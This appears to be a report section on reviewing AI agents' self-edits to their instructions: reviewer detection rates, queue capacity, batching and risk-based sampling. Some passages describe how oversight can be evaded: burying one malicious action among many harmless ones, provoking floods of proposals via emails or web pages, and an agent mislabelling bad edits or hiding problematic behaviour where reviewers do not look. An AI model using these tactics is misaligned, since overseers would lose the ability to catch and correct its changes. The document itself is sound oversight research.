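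Respondents trusted AI-written code less than a person's, even when it had passed its tests. They said how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed its tests without asking for more explanation. For changes to documentation, 85% were willing if a person had written it and 67% if AI had. The gap was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), at 52% for a person and 20% for AI. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, because the question about AI always came second and its wording mentioned human explanation.

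An instruction edit that the agent describes as only tidying the text is the closest equivalent to refactoring. If an agent shortens a skill from forty lines to twenty-five and says that nothing has changed, the reviewer has to confirm that every rule survived. The reviewers in the survey had learned to be suspicious of such claims about code, and it would make sense for reviewers of instruction edits to be suspicious too.

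Other parts of the respondents' approach are harder to apply to self-edits. They protected themselves by passing work back to whoever submitted the change, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it. A self-edit comes from an agent, which can revise the text but can't be held responsible for a payment six months later.

The person whose correction prompted the edit comes closest. In the invoice example, Maria could check the proposal first, since she could say in a few seconds that she never mentioned 2%. A second person should still review it, because Maria may not know how her colleagues use the skill.

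### Lapses people choose and lapses they miss

Surveys can show how carefully people work only if people know this themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me* and found that they only sometimes knew. Some had decided to check less, based on the stakes, the time they had and how well the AI had done so far. One participant knowingly cut corners and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

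Other lapses went unnoticed at the time. A participant who was often busy said, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another started paying attention only after the AI had cited an article that didn't exist. People could also stay active without thinking by approving commands or typing "fix this" until the program worked.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which they knew where the faults were. Each of 36 participants completed six small Python programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, wrong in two where it failed a visible check, and wrong in two where it had a silent defect, which passed the check. The instructions warned that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

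Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The share ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Skill in Python helped. Beginners resolved 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this pattern holds for self-edits, an accountant would review the invoice rule better than someone who knows how agents work.

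Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught it. Asking reviewers how carefully they checked may therefore be more informative than asking whether they are sure.

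Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the code after finding the defect, so participants who missed it would not necessarily have found it with five more minutes.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants who had just seen the agent's code fail its check resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task. When a correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the overall rate was about the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). The rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second. By then participants had seen how their first three solutions did, but they had also had more practice.

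Silent defects resemble bad self-edits more closely than most of the faults in other experiments do, because both get past the automatic check. But the participants had some advantages over a reviewer of self-edits, since they had the full requirements and could run the code to see what it did.

### When records and answers disagree

Of the 239 practitioners surveyed, 200 described how their reviewing had changed, and 63% of those described checking AI-written code more actively. At He and colleagues' company, reviewers each commented on no more pull requests than before and approved twice as many without comment. Both accounts may be accurate, because the survey covered different people, many recruited through open-source projects. A single reviewer could also fit both descriptions if she examines a few risky changes more closely than before and approves the rest without comment, and she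 would probably remember the careful reviews when surveyed.

The company's records can't settle this because they don't include motives. The approval rates Anthropic reports for permission prompts have the same limitation. Surveys do collect motives, but they can't yield a detection rate because respondents can't report defects they never noticed. Dissanayake and colleagues could calculate a detection rate because they had planted the defects, but only for short tasks with no consequences outside the laboratory.

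A company that reviews its agents' self-edits could collect all three kinds of evidence about the same decisions. Its software could record reading times and, right after a few randomly chosen approvals, ask the reviewer how carefully she had checked the edit and why she approved it. Someone with plenty of time could then re-examine those same edits, much as *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged a sample of overrides.

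If this second reader found bad edits among the approvals, the reasons the reviewer gave at the time would help the company choose a remedy.

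## Calculating how many self-edits one person can review

With an hour a day, one person can probably review as few as one or two self-edits well or as many as fifteen, depending on how long each takes and how many are bad. This range is calculated because nobody seems to have published a measurement. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions unless a source is named.

### Capacity and load

Let proposals arrive at an average rate of λ per day. Each needs t minutes of careful review, and the reviewer has H minutes a day. Then

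capacity = H / t

load = λt / H

Capacity is the number of proposals one reviewer can check carefully in a day. Load is the time new proposals need divided by the time she has, so a load above 1 means she can't keep up. The value of t has to be the time she needs to catch a stated share of bad proposals, which may be longer than the time she actually spends.

Suppose a company runs ten agents and each makes four proposals a day. A careful review takes 6 minutes, and the reviewer has 60 minutes a day. She can carefully review ten of the forty proposals, so the load is 4. To get through all forty, she would have 90 seconds for each.

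Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, applies the same condition to patent examination, court filings and peer review: the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' time. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, expect that past some ratio of arrivals to capacity, review stops influencing decisions at all, rather than only getting gradually worse. They give no value for that ratio and say their argument doesn't need one, but a company would need one to decide how many agents to run.

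Naito also shows that hiring reviewers only delays overload if load keeps growing by a constant percentage. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years. This is a serious problem for a patent office, which can't stop people from applying. It is less serious for self-edits because the company decides how many agents it runs and can limit how often they propose changes.

### Waiting before the queue overflows

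Proposals can wait a long time even when the load is below 1. They arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a reviewer may have nothing to do one morning and six proposals waiting the next. She can't save the idle time for later. In the standard model of a queue with one server, where arrivals and service times are both random, the mean time from arrival to decision is

t / (1 − load).

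The table applies this formula to a reviewer who needs 6 minutes per proposal and has one hour for reviewing each working day.

| Proposals per day | Load | Mean reviewing time until a decision | In working days | Average number in the queue |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 120 minutes | 2 | 19 |

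Going from eight proposals a day to nine doubles the delay, and going from nine to nine and a half doubles it again. At nine proposals, the reviewer still has six spare minutes a day, so a manager might reasonably overestimate how much more she can take on.

The delay also depends on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI drafts, using a more general formula for the time an item waits before anyone starts on it:

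mean wait = load / (1 − load) × (1 + c²) / 2 × t

Here c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. The standard model has a c² of 1. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, c² would be 0, and at 90% load the average time from a proposal's arrival to its decision would be 33 minutes instead of 60. If eight reviews in ten took 2 minutes and the other two took 22, the average review would still take 6 minutes, but the average time to a decision would rise to 81 minutes.

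Self-edits probably vary at least that much. A reviewer can decide on a change to a date format in seconds, but for the invoice rule she has to look through an old session and other files. Proposals may also come in bursts, such as when a new accounting system leads several agents to propose corrections on the same morning. Bursts lengthen the wait further, so a company that wants decisions within a day should probably plan for a load of about 80%, or eight proposals a day in this example.

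### What happens to the other thirty

At a load of 4, the reviewer can't read all forty proposals carefully, however she schedules them. She can let them pile up, leave some unread or spend less time on each.

*AI Space Physics* (2026) describes the backlog with a simple equation:

backlog tomorrow = max(0, backlog today + arrivals − capacity)

The company's backlog grows by 30 proposals a day and reaches 600 after 20 working days. If the reviewer takes the oldest first, a proposal that arrives then will wait about 60 working days. If all ten agents shared one queue with OpenClaw's default cap of 50, the queue would fill on the second day.

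A backlog is fairly safe because no bad edit takes effect, though the company loses the benefit of good edits and some proposals become stale. Rejecting thirty proposals unread is about as safe but loses the good ones for certain. Approving them unread is dangerous, and a Hermes user can do it with a single command. If the reviewer reads ten carefully and catches two thirds of the bad ones among them, but approves the other thirty unread, she catches only a sixth of all the bad proposals.

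Shortening reviews can make them less accurate. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Patent applications are far longer than self-edits, but reviewers of both face similar pressure, since approval is usually the quickest way to finish.

How detection improves with time determines whether a reviewer should read a few proposals carefully or all of them quickly. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, she catches the most errors in the first minutes and fewer in each further minute, and she misses some however long she looks. Because of these diminishing returns, she should spread her time across the proposals. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, studied people watching camera feeds and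 assumed an S-shaped curve, on which accuracy stays low at first and then rises steeply. They proved that, with such a curve, someone who has many identical tasks and too little time for all of them should divide the time equally among some and skip the rest. The best number to attempt is the m that maximises m × f(T/m), where T is the total time and f(x) is the chance of a correct decision after x minutes.

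The next table shows both cases for the forty proposals, assuming that unread proposals go live. The detection rates are invented, and the two curves give the same rate for reviews of 6 minutes or more.

| Use of the hour | Detection rate per review, early gains | Share of all bad proposals caught | Detection rate per review, slow start | Share of all bad proposals caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
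| 40 reviews of 1.5 minutes | 29% | 29% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 reviews of 3 minutes | 47% | 24% | 26% | 13% |
| 10 reviews of 6 minutes | 67% | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 5 reviews of 12 minutes | 78% | 10% | 78% | 10% |

If most of the gains come early in a review, the reviewer does best to read every edit quickly. If they come late, quick reading is the worst plan and ten careful reviews are the best. Both curves probably apply to self-edits, depending on the fault. A reviewer can spot an edit that tells the agent to ignore its permissions at a glance, but would achieve almost nothing by rereading the text of the invoice rule for 90 seconds.

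Quick reviews may not save time. Bartolucci and Vivo count repairing missed errors as part of the same team's workload. Suppose that 2% of proposals are bad and that each one she misses takes three hours to trace and undo. Under the more favourable curve, forty quick reviews a day would let through about 0.57 bad edits, and repairing them would take an average of 102 minutes a day, longer than the reviews themselves. Ten careful reviews, with the other thirty proposals left waiting, would lead to about 12 minutes of repairs. The company might not notice most of the bad edits, which would keep the repair time low but leave the faults in place.

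A reviewer who skips or hurries isn't necessarily tired or biased. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, she checks a draft only when her estimate of the risk exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of a minute of her time / (effectiveness of a minute's review × cost of a missed error)

As the queue grows, each minute she spends delays more items, so the threshold rises. In one of their numerical examples, risky drafts become more common, the extra checking creates congestion, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. She would then skip a draft she thought had a 25% chance of being wrong, which she would have checked before. The result assumes that she estimates risk well and weighs delay against error correctly. Someone who only glanced at the invoice rule would probably greatly underestimate its risk.

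*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of decisions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With that limit set at 25, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones. When an unreliable automatic guard allowed 36% of the actions and the reviewer saw only the rest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect also conflicts with Anthropic's results.

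Turan's simulation suggests a way to attack a review queue. When the guard sent most routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who surrounded one malicious action with 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time. Someone who could feed an agent emails or web pages might similarly provoke dozens of harmless self-edit proposals before a malicious one.

### What an approval is worth

An approval is useful to the extent that it makes a bad edit less likely. With p for prevalence, d for the detection rate and f for the false rejection rate, Bayes' rule gives the share of approved edits that are bad:

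p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

This example uses 1,000 proposals, of which 2% are bad, and a false rejection rate of 3%. The detection rates in the table, 13.6% for people and 89% for the classifier, come from Anthropic's test with planted commands, so neither was measured on self-edits. The 3% is the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse, and applying it to both rows is an assumption.

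| Detection rate | Bad edits approved | Good edits approved | Share of approved edits that are bad | Bad edits rejected | Good edits rejected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13.6% | 17 | 951 | 1.8% | 3 | 29 |
| 89% | 2 | 951 | 0.2% | 18 | 29 |

At the lower detection rate, review reduces the share of bad edits from 2% to 1.8%. The reviewer rejects about ten good edits for every bad one she stops, so the company might get better skills by approving everything and having her work on something else. At the higher rate, an approved edit is almost nine times less likely to be bad than an unreviewed one. The approval rates are nearly the same, about 97% at the lower detection rate and 95% at the higher one.

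Even a small share of bad edits adds up when every approved edit stays in the agent's instructions. If each approved edit independently has a 1.8% chance of being bad, a set of forty has about an even chance of containing at least one bad edit. At 0.2%, the chance is about 8%.

A company with a weak reviewer also gets a misleading picture of its agents. The company sees only the bad proposals she rejects, which make up p × d of the total, as Naito points out for institutions in general. Here she would find 3 of the 20, and the company might conclude that its agents almost never write a bad edit.

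### Conflicts between edits

Two edits that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the reviewer has approved the invoice rule, which lets the agent pay when a bill is less than 2% above the order. A month later the agent proposes updating each repeating order to the last price paid so that the records agree, which also looks sensible. With both rules in place, a supplier could raise its price by 1.9% every month without anyone receiving a question, because the agent would compare each bill only with the previous month's price. After twelve bills the price would be about 25% higher.

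Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about whole agents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. They recommend testing the complete system because agents that each pass their own safety tests can still fail when they work together.

To find conflicts between edits, a reviewer has to compare them in pairs, and n edits form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten edits form 45 pairs, forty form 780, and eighty form 3,160. At 30 seconds a pair, checking all the pairs among one day's forty proposals would take six and a half hours. This overstates the work, because most pairs concern unrelated tasks. If the forty edits were spread evenly over eight skills, only 80 pairs would fall within the same skill, and these would take 40 minutes to check. But the agent can load several skills for one task, so some of the other 700 pairs could conflict too. The count also omits conflicts among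 three or more edits, and between new edits and older instructions.

If a careful review includes a search for conflicts, t will grow with every edit the company accepts, although the simple formula for capacity treats it as fixed. A reviewer who managed ten proposals a day in the first month might manage six in the twelfth while working just as carefully.

### From one estimate to a range

The number of proposals a company can safely let one person decide also depends on prevalence, which H/t leaves out. Suppose the company tolerates one bad edit reaching its live skills per month of 20 working days. If the prevalence is p and a reviewer catches a share d of the bad proposals, she can decide 1/[p(1 − d)] proposals a month before the expected number of bad ones she misses reaches one. If she catches two thirds of them, she can decide 15 proposals a day at a prevalence of 1%, 7.5 at 2% and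 1.5 at 10%.

The table gives the lower of this limit and the number of reviews that fit into 80% of an hour a day. Each review is assumed to take as long as the reviewer needs to catch two thirds of the bad proposals, which depends on how difficult the edits are.

| Minutes per careful review | 1% of proposals bad | 2% bad | 10% bad |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
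| 12 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |

A second hour a day would raise the middle figure in the 1% column from 8 to 15, but would not change any figure in the 10% column. In that case, the company should probably improve the agent or turn off its self-edits before worrying about reviewers. A company whose edits only affect formatting could tolerate far more than one bad edit a month, while one whose agents make payments might tolerate fewer.

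None of these figures comes close to forty. To review that many at 80% load, the company would need five hours of careful reading a day. To stay within its limit of one bad edit a month, it would also need agents that wrote fewer than four bad edits per thousand.

Engineers usually estimate how many robots one person can supervise by calculating fan-out, the average time between a robot's requests for attention divided by the time it takes to deal with one. In the example with ten agents, each agent makes one proposal per 15 minutes of reviewing time and a review takes 6 minutes, so the fan-out is 2.5 agents. *FleetScape* (2026) uses the formula to choose fleet sizes for a study of drone operators. In its pilot studies, replanning a route took about 51 seconds and taking manual control took about 38, and each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds on average. *From Warfighting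 Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots at once. That number doesn't apply to reviewing self-edits, because an operator can see on a map that a drone needs a new route, but a bad instruction may look fine to a reviewer.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that predicted fan-out fell by up to 67% once they included waiting times, mainly the delays caused by operators losing track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system that called on the operator only for exceptions, it fell by 36%. If the 6 minutes per self-edit left out the time a reviewer needs to remember what a skill does and who uses it, similar cuts would reduce the reviewer's capacity from ten proposals a day to between three and six.

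### Measuring the inputs

A company could replace most of these assumptions with measurements within a few months. Its logs already contain the number of proposals. It should measure H by recording the time reviewers actually spend, because a scheduled hour may shrink to 20 minutes in a busy week. It should measure t by timing the whole review, including the search through sessions and other files, and record the spread as well as the average.

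Review time alone isn't enough to calculate capacity, because someone who approves everything in ten seconds would appear able to review a huge number of edits. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, though they don't suggest a number. They also recommend tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent per item and how many deliberately inserted errors reviewers catch. If the load exceeds the maximum, they would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also propose comparing decisions made under normal load with decisions made on the same cases with enough time. Varying the time allowed would show whether detection improves early or late in a review, and therefore whether short reviews are worth doing.

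Measured rates will stay uncertain for a while. If a reviewer caught 20 of 30 inserted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%. Prevalence is harder to measure because bad edits are rare, so someone has to examine many ordinary proposals thoroughly to find them. Four bad edits among 200 would suggest a prevalence of 2%, but anything from 0.8% to 5% would be plausible. With a detection rate of two thirds and a tolerance of one missed bad edit a month, that range would put the limit between three and nineteen proposals a day.

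## Batching edits and choosing which ones to read

A reviewer who can decide on three to nineteen proposals a day needs a way to handle forty. She can group related proposals, limit how many can wait at once, or read the risky ones and a random sample of the rest. Grouping and limits make sense, but there is little evidence on how well they work. The evidence for choosing by risk is much better and comes from software companies, although even a good risk score leaves some bad changes unread.

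### Grouping by time, skill and cause

Batching by time means holding the proposals that arrive in a day or a week and reviewing them in one session. This is easy to set up and reduces interruptions, but the proposals may have nothing in common. Batching by skill groups all proposals that would change the same skill, so the reviewer has to read that skill only once. Batching by cause groups proposals that respond to the same problem, even if they would change different skills.

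Suppose Maria's department gets these five proposals in one week.

| Day | Skill | Proposed rule | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | *supplier-invoices* | Pay without asking if the bill differs from the order by less than 2%. | Maria's complaint about an exchange rate |
| Tuesday | *supplier-invoices* | Pay foreign-currency bills without asking if the difference is under €5. | A colleague's complaint about a similar question |
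| Wednesday | *supplier-invoices* | Write dates as day, month, year. | A misread date |
| Thursday | *supplier-invoices* | Always ask before paying more than the order. | An overpaid bill |
| Friday | *purchase-orders* | Update repeating orders to the last price paid. | An order that didn't match its bill |

A reviewer who clears the queue every evening sees one of these a day, and might approve all five because each looks reasonable. If she groups them by skill, she will notice that Monday's and Tuesday's proposals address the same problem and that Thursday's contradicts both. She can then ask the department who may approve a payment above the order, and settle all three with one answer. But she would still miss Friday's proposal, which together with Monday's would let a supplier raise its price a little every month. Grouping by cause would put Friday's proposal with those three, because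 every proposal except the date rule concerns bills that don't match their orders.

Grouping proposals by cause is harder to automate than grouping them by skill. Software can identify which skill a proposal would change, but someone has to judge whether two complaints are about the same problem. If the agent makes that judgment, it could file a bad edit under a harmless label such as "currency fixes". Grouping by skill is therefore probably the better default, and a search for shared terms such as "purchase order" could find related proposals for other skills.

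Grouping can also save time. Suppose a reviewer spends 6 minutes on a proposal, with 4 spent reading the skill and finding out who uses it, and 2 on the edit and its session. Reviewing the four invoice proposals on separate days takes 24 minutes, while reviewing them together takes 15, including 3 minutes to compare the six pairs.

It is less clear whether grouping makes reviewers more accurate. Baum and colleagues' experiment on grouping related parts of a code change was inconclusive. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 21% of respondents did related reviews together to avoid switching between subjects. This method ranked last of eight ways of managing attention by reported helpfulness, though the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes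 together, so that people can judge related actions side by side. They don't test this design idea.

Batching also tempts reviewers to approve everything at once. Suppose a batch has 40 proposals, 39 about dates and file names and one about the 2% invoice rule. The reviewer opens five, finds them harmless and approves the whole batch. If 2% of proposals are bad in general, each one is probably fine, but there is about an even chance that at least one of the 40 is bad, as calculated earlier. For a batch of five, the chance is 10%.

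The software can avoid this by showing proposals as a group but prompting for a separate decision on each. If some are true duplicates, the agent can merge them into one proposal, which the reviewer then reads in full.

### Limits on batches and on the queue

If a reviewer compares every pair of proposals in a batch and spends 30 seconds on each pair, a batch of five takes 5 minutes and a batch of ten takes more than 22. A limit of about five related proposals would be a reasonable start, though it comes from this calculation and not from measuring which batch size works best.

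Programmers have a similar problem with large changes. Among the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 47% said that at least half the time they came across a pull request that was too large. Only 18% had used or seen a rule that blocks pull requests above a certain size or complexity, but 11% named it as one of the two most helpful measures they knew. The same share named assigning more people or hours to review, although 31% had experience of that. People who have worked with a size limit seem to like it, but that isn't evidence that they catch more defects.

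A limit on pending proposals controls how long each one waits. If the reviewer takes the oldest first, then

longest wait = limit on pending proposals / decisions per day.

If a reviewer makes ten decisions a day and the queue is limited to 20 proposals, no proposal waits more than about two days. Salesforce already limits the size of each bundle, and OpenClaw limits the number of waiting drafts. The limit only helps if the agent stops proposing when the queue is full. If the software discards or applies the oldest proposals to make room, the reviewer no longer decides what happens to them.

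One busy agent could fill a company's shared queue, so it makes sense to limit each source as well. Meta does this for code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some low-risk changes without a human reviewer. Meta's coding agent works from stored prompts, one for each kind of task, and each prompt has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Prompts with a good safety record get higher limits. For self-edits, a limit per agent would also make it harder to bury a malicious proposal among dozens of harmless ones, as the attacker did in Turan's simulation.

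The main objection to a limit is that it turns away late proposals regardless of their value. An urgent correction submitted on Friday could be shut out by a date-format change submitted on Monday. Letting each agent withdraw one of its own waiting proposals to make room would help. Agents might also get around the limit by packing several changes into one proposal, so the software should count changes in behaviour instead of files or submissions.

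### Scoring proposals by what they could do

Even with grouping and limits, a reviewer may have more proposals than she can read. Risk-based sampling lets her choose which ones to read. The company scores each proposal by risk, and the reviewer reads every proposal in the top tier, then a random sample of the others. She then uses what she finds in the sample to estimate how many bad proposals remain unread.

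For self-edits, a company can base the score on six questions.

| Risk factor | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wider permissions | Could the agent use a tool, file or account that it couldn't use before? | A skill that lets the agent send email without asking |
| Scripts | Does the edit add or change something that the computer will run? | A script that renames files in a shared folder |
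| Outside text | Did the idea come from a web page, email or document that someone outside the company wrote? | A payment instruction copied from a supplier's bill |
| Shared use | Will people who took no part in the conversation load the edit? | A rule in a department's common skill |
| Removed restriction | Does the edit delete or weaken an instruction to stop, ask or check? | Replacing "always ask" with "ask if unsure" |
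| Difficult reversal | Could the agent do something that restoring the old text wouldn't undo? | A bank transfer or a message to a customer |

A proposal could go in the top tier if it widens permissions, includes a script or removes a restriction. Any two of the other factors could also be enough, but one alone might not be, since a shared rule about date formats is usually harmless. The 2% invoice rule would go in the top tier because it removes an instruction to ask. It would also qualify on the other factors, because five people share it and the company may not get an overpayment back.

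Software can check several of these factors without understanding the edit. It can compare the permissions in the old and new files, look for scripts, and check the session for any web page or email the agent had read. Removed restrictions are harder to detect. A search for deleted words such as "ask", "never" and "only" would catch the invoice rule but miss a subtler rewording, which a person or another model would have to judge.

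Software can easily count the lines changed in an edit, but that count is a poor score for choosing which self-edits to read, because deleting the word "not" can do more harm than rewriting a page. Size can be a weak signal even in code. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which code changes would cause incidents at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. They had 149 changes that engineers had traced to incidents and 2,831 others. They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of risky changes a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

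A model given only the amount of change, such as lines added and files touched, had an F1 of 0.57. One using only the structure of the code, such as how deeply its conditions were nested, reached 0.81. The full model scored 0.85, and removing the measures of change size did not lower its score. The structural measures included file length, so the comparison doesn't fully separate size from complexity. English instructions also have no direct equivalent of nested code, so the useful lesson is to score edits by what they do rather than by their length.

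### What risk scores have achieved in software

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) analysed more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. Its model used 14 facts about each change, including the number of files, the developer's experience and whether the change was meant to fix a defect. On average, the model flagged 64% of the changes that introduced defects, and about a third of its warnings were right.

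The researchers then asked how many defect-inducing changes a team would find if it could read only 20% of all changed lines. A team that started with the changes most likely to be defective would have found only 5% of them in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, compared with 20% in a random order. This is probably because a few large, risky changes took up most of the lines the team could read. When the model instead predicted defects per changed line, the team would have found 28% in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones, or 35% across all eleven projects.

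For self-edits, the equivalent would be to rank proposals in the top tier by

chance that the edit is bad × harm if it is bad / minutes to review it.

The formula should include harm. Kamei and colleagues gave every defect the same weight, so a method that finds 35% of all defects could still miss the few that matter most.

Measuring review effort by counting lines can also be misleading. In *Supervised vs Unsupervised Models*, Huang, Xia and Lo (2017) retested the Kamei ranking on the six open-source projects, always predicting later changes from earlier ones. They compared it with a simple rule that needs no training, which is to read changes to small files first. They also built their own method, which selects the changes that look defective and ranks them from smallest to largest. The table gives their results for the same budget of 20% of changed lines, averaged over the six projects.

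| Order of reading | Share of changes read | Share of defect-inducing changes found | False alarms before the first real defect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicted defects per line | 33% | 31% | 4 |
| Small files first | 60% | 43% | 70 |
| Likely defective, smallest first | 33% | 46% | 15 |

Huang and colleagues objected to the small-files rule because it made people inspect more than twice as many changes and check dozens of false alarms before finding a defect. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) likewise found that simple rules often catch as large a share of defects as trained models, but their warnings are less accurate.

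The table shows a further problem if review effort depends on the number of changes. A random 33% of the changes would contain about 33% of the bad ones on average. Ranking by defects per line did no better than that, the small-files rule did worse, and only the combined method did better. Self-edits are closer to this case because the reviewer has to open a session and a skill for each one, however short it is.

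Meta's results are easier to apply because they are measured in changes. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested the company's risk score on 181,052 changes, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused severe faults for users. The score in use at the time came from a simple statistical model based on, among other things, the number of files a change touched, its author's experience, and whether the same file had caused a severe fault before. The researchers compared it with language models they had trained on past changes.

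| Share of changes held back | Severe faults in that share, simple model | Severe faults in that share, best language model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

This is strong evidence that a company can predict risk, because Meta's experts trace each severe fault to its cause, the test used changes made after those in the training data, and the better model did about as well in a second part of the company. But more than half of the severe faults were outside the riskiest tenth of changes, and a reviewer may also miss the fault in a change that is held back. A reviewer who caught two thirds of the severe faults in that tenth would stop 28% of all severe faults. She would also rarely see a bad change, because about 140 changes in that tenth were harmless for each one that caused a severe fault.

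The Prime Video results look far better. The full model found 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of its warnings were correct, which implies that it flagged only about 4% of all changes. Part of the difference may come from how the model was tested. Kurup and colleagues divided their changes into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine, so the model could be trained on changes made after the ones it was tested on. Huang and colleagues avoided this method because future data isn't available in practice.

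A score trained on past incidents also has few examples to learn from when an error is rare and severe. A company whose agents have never sent customer data to a stranger has no examples of edits that led to it. Some factors should therefore put an edit in the top tier regardless of how likely it is to be bad. Meta combines its score with fixed exclusions. For example, RADAR doesn't approve changes to code that falls under financial reporting rules, however low their score. For the worst outcomes, a company should also have a safeguard that doesn't depend on the text, such as a spending limit in the payment system.

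### Sampling the rest

Suppose 200 self-edits arrive and 4 of them are bad. A reviewer with no risk score reads 20 at random. The sample contains no bad edit only if all four are among the 180 she doesn't read, and the chance of that is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) = 0.65.

Her sample therefore has about a 35% chance of including at least one bad edit. She also has to recognise it, and if she detects two thirds of the bad edits she reads, her chance of catching at least one falls to 24%. If she detects only 13.6% of them, the rate Anthropic measured for permission prompts, the chance would be about 5%.

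| Edits read, of 200 | Chance of including a bad edit | Chance of catching one, at a detection rate of two thirds | Average number caught, of 4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 35% | 24% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 69% | 52% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 94% | 80% | 1.3 |

The reviewer would have to read 105 of the 200 edits for a 95% chance of including even one bad edit. A small random sample is therefore a poor way to stop bad edits, but it is useful for showing how many the reviewer is probably missing.

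Now suppose the company scores its edits. The forty proposals and ten careful reviews a day in the earlier example come to 200 proposals and 50 reviews in a working week. The reviewer could read 30 top-tier edits and a random 20 of the other 170. If the top tier contained two of the four bad edits, as Meta's figures roughly suggest, she would catch an average of 1.5 a week, compared with 0.7 if she read 50 at random. She might catch slightly more by reading the 50 highest-scoring edits, but then she would never learn which bad edits had received low scores.

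To estimate the number of bad edits in the lower tier, she can use

bad edits found in the sample × (edits in the tier / edits read) / detection rate.

If she finds one bad edit in the sample, she can estimate that the tier contains 1 × (170/20) / (2/3), or about 13, bad edits. This estimate is very uncertain, since one bad edit in 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. It is still a good reason to read more of that tier, starting with edits that share the bad edit's cause or source.

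Usually she will find none, which doesn't mean that there are none. If a share p of the edits is bad, the chance that n random edits are all good is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/n.

By the rule of three, a reviewer who finds no bad edits in a sample of 20 can be about 95% confident that fewer than 15% of the tier is bad, which still allows for more than 20 bad edits among the 170. After 300 clean edits, which take fifteen weeks to sample, the upper limit is 1%.

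The rule holds only if she recognises every bad edit she reads. If she detects only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). With d at about two-thirds, 20 clean edits rule out only a bad-edit share above 22%, and 300 rule out a share above 1.5%. It therefore makes sense to spend longer on each sampled edit than on an ordinary review, or to give some to a second reader.

The sample also has to be random. If the reviewer picks edits that look interesting or are at the top of the list, the formula no longer applies. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what people won't inspect could confine its problematic behaviour to those places. It could learn, for example, that nobody reads formatting edits. If software draws the sample at random, the agent can't predict which formatting edits will be read.

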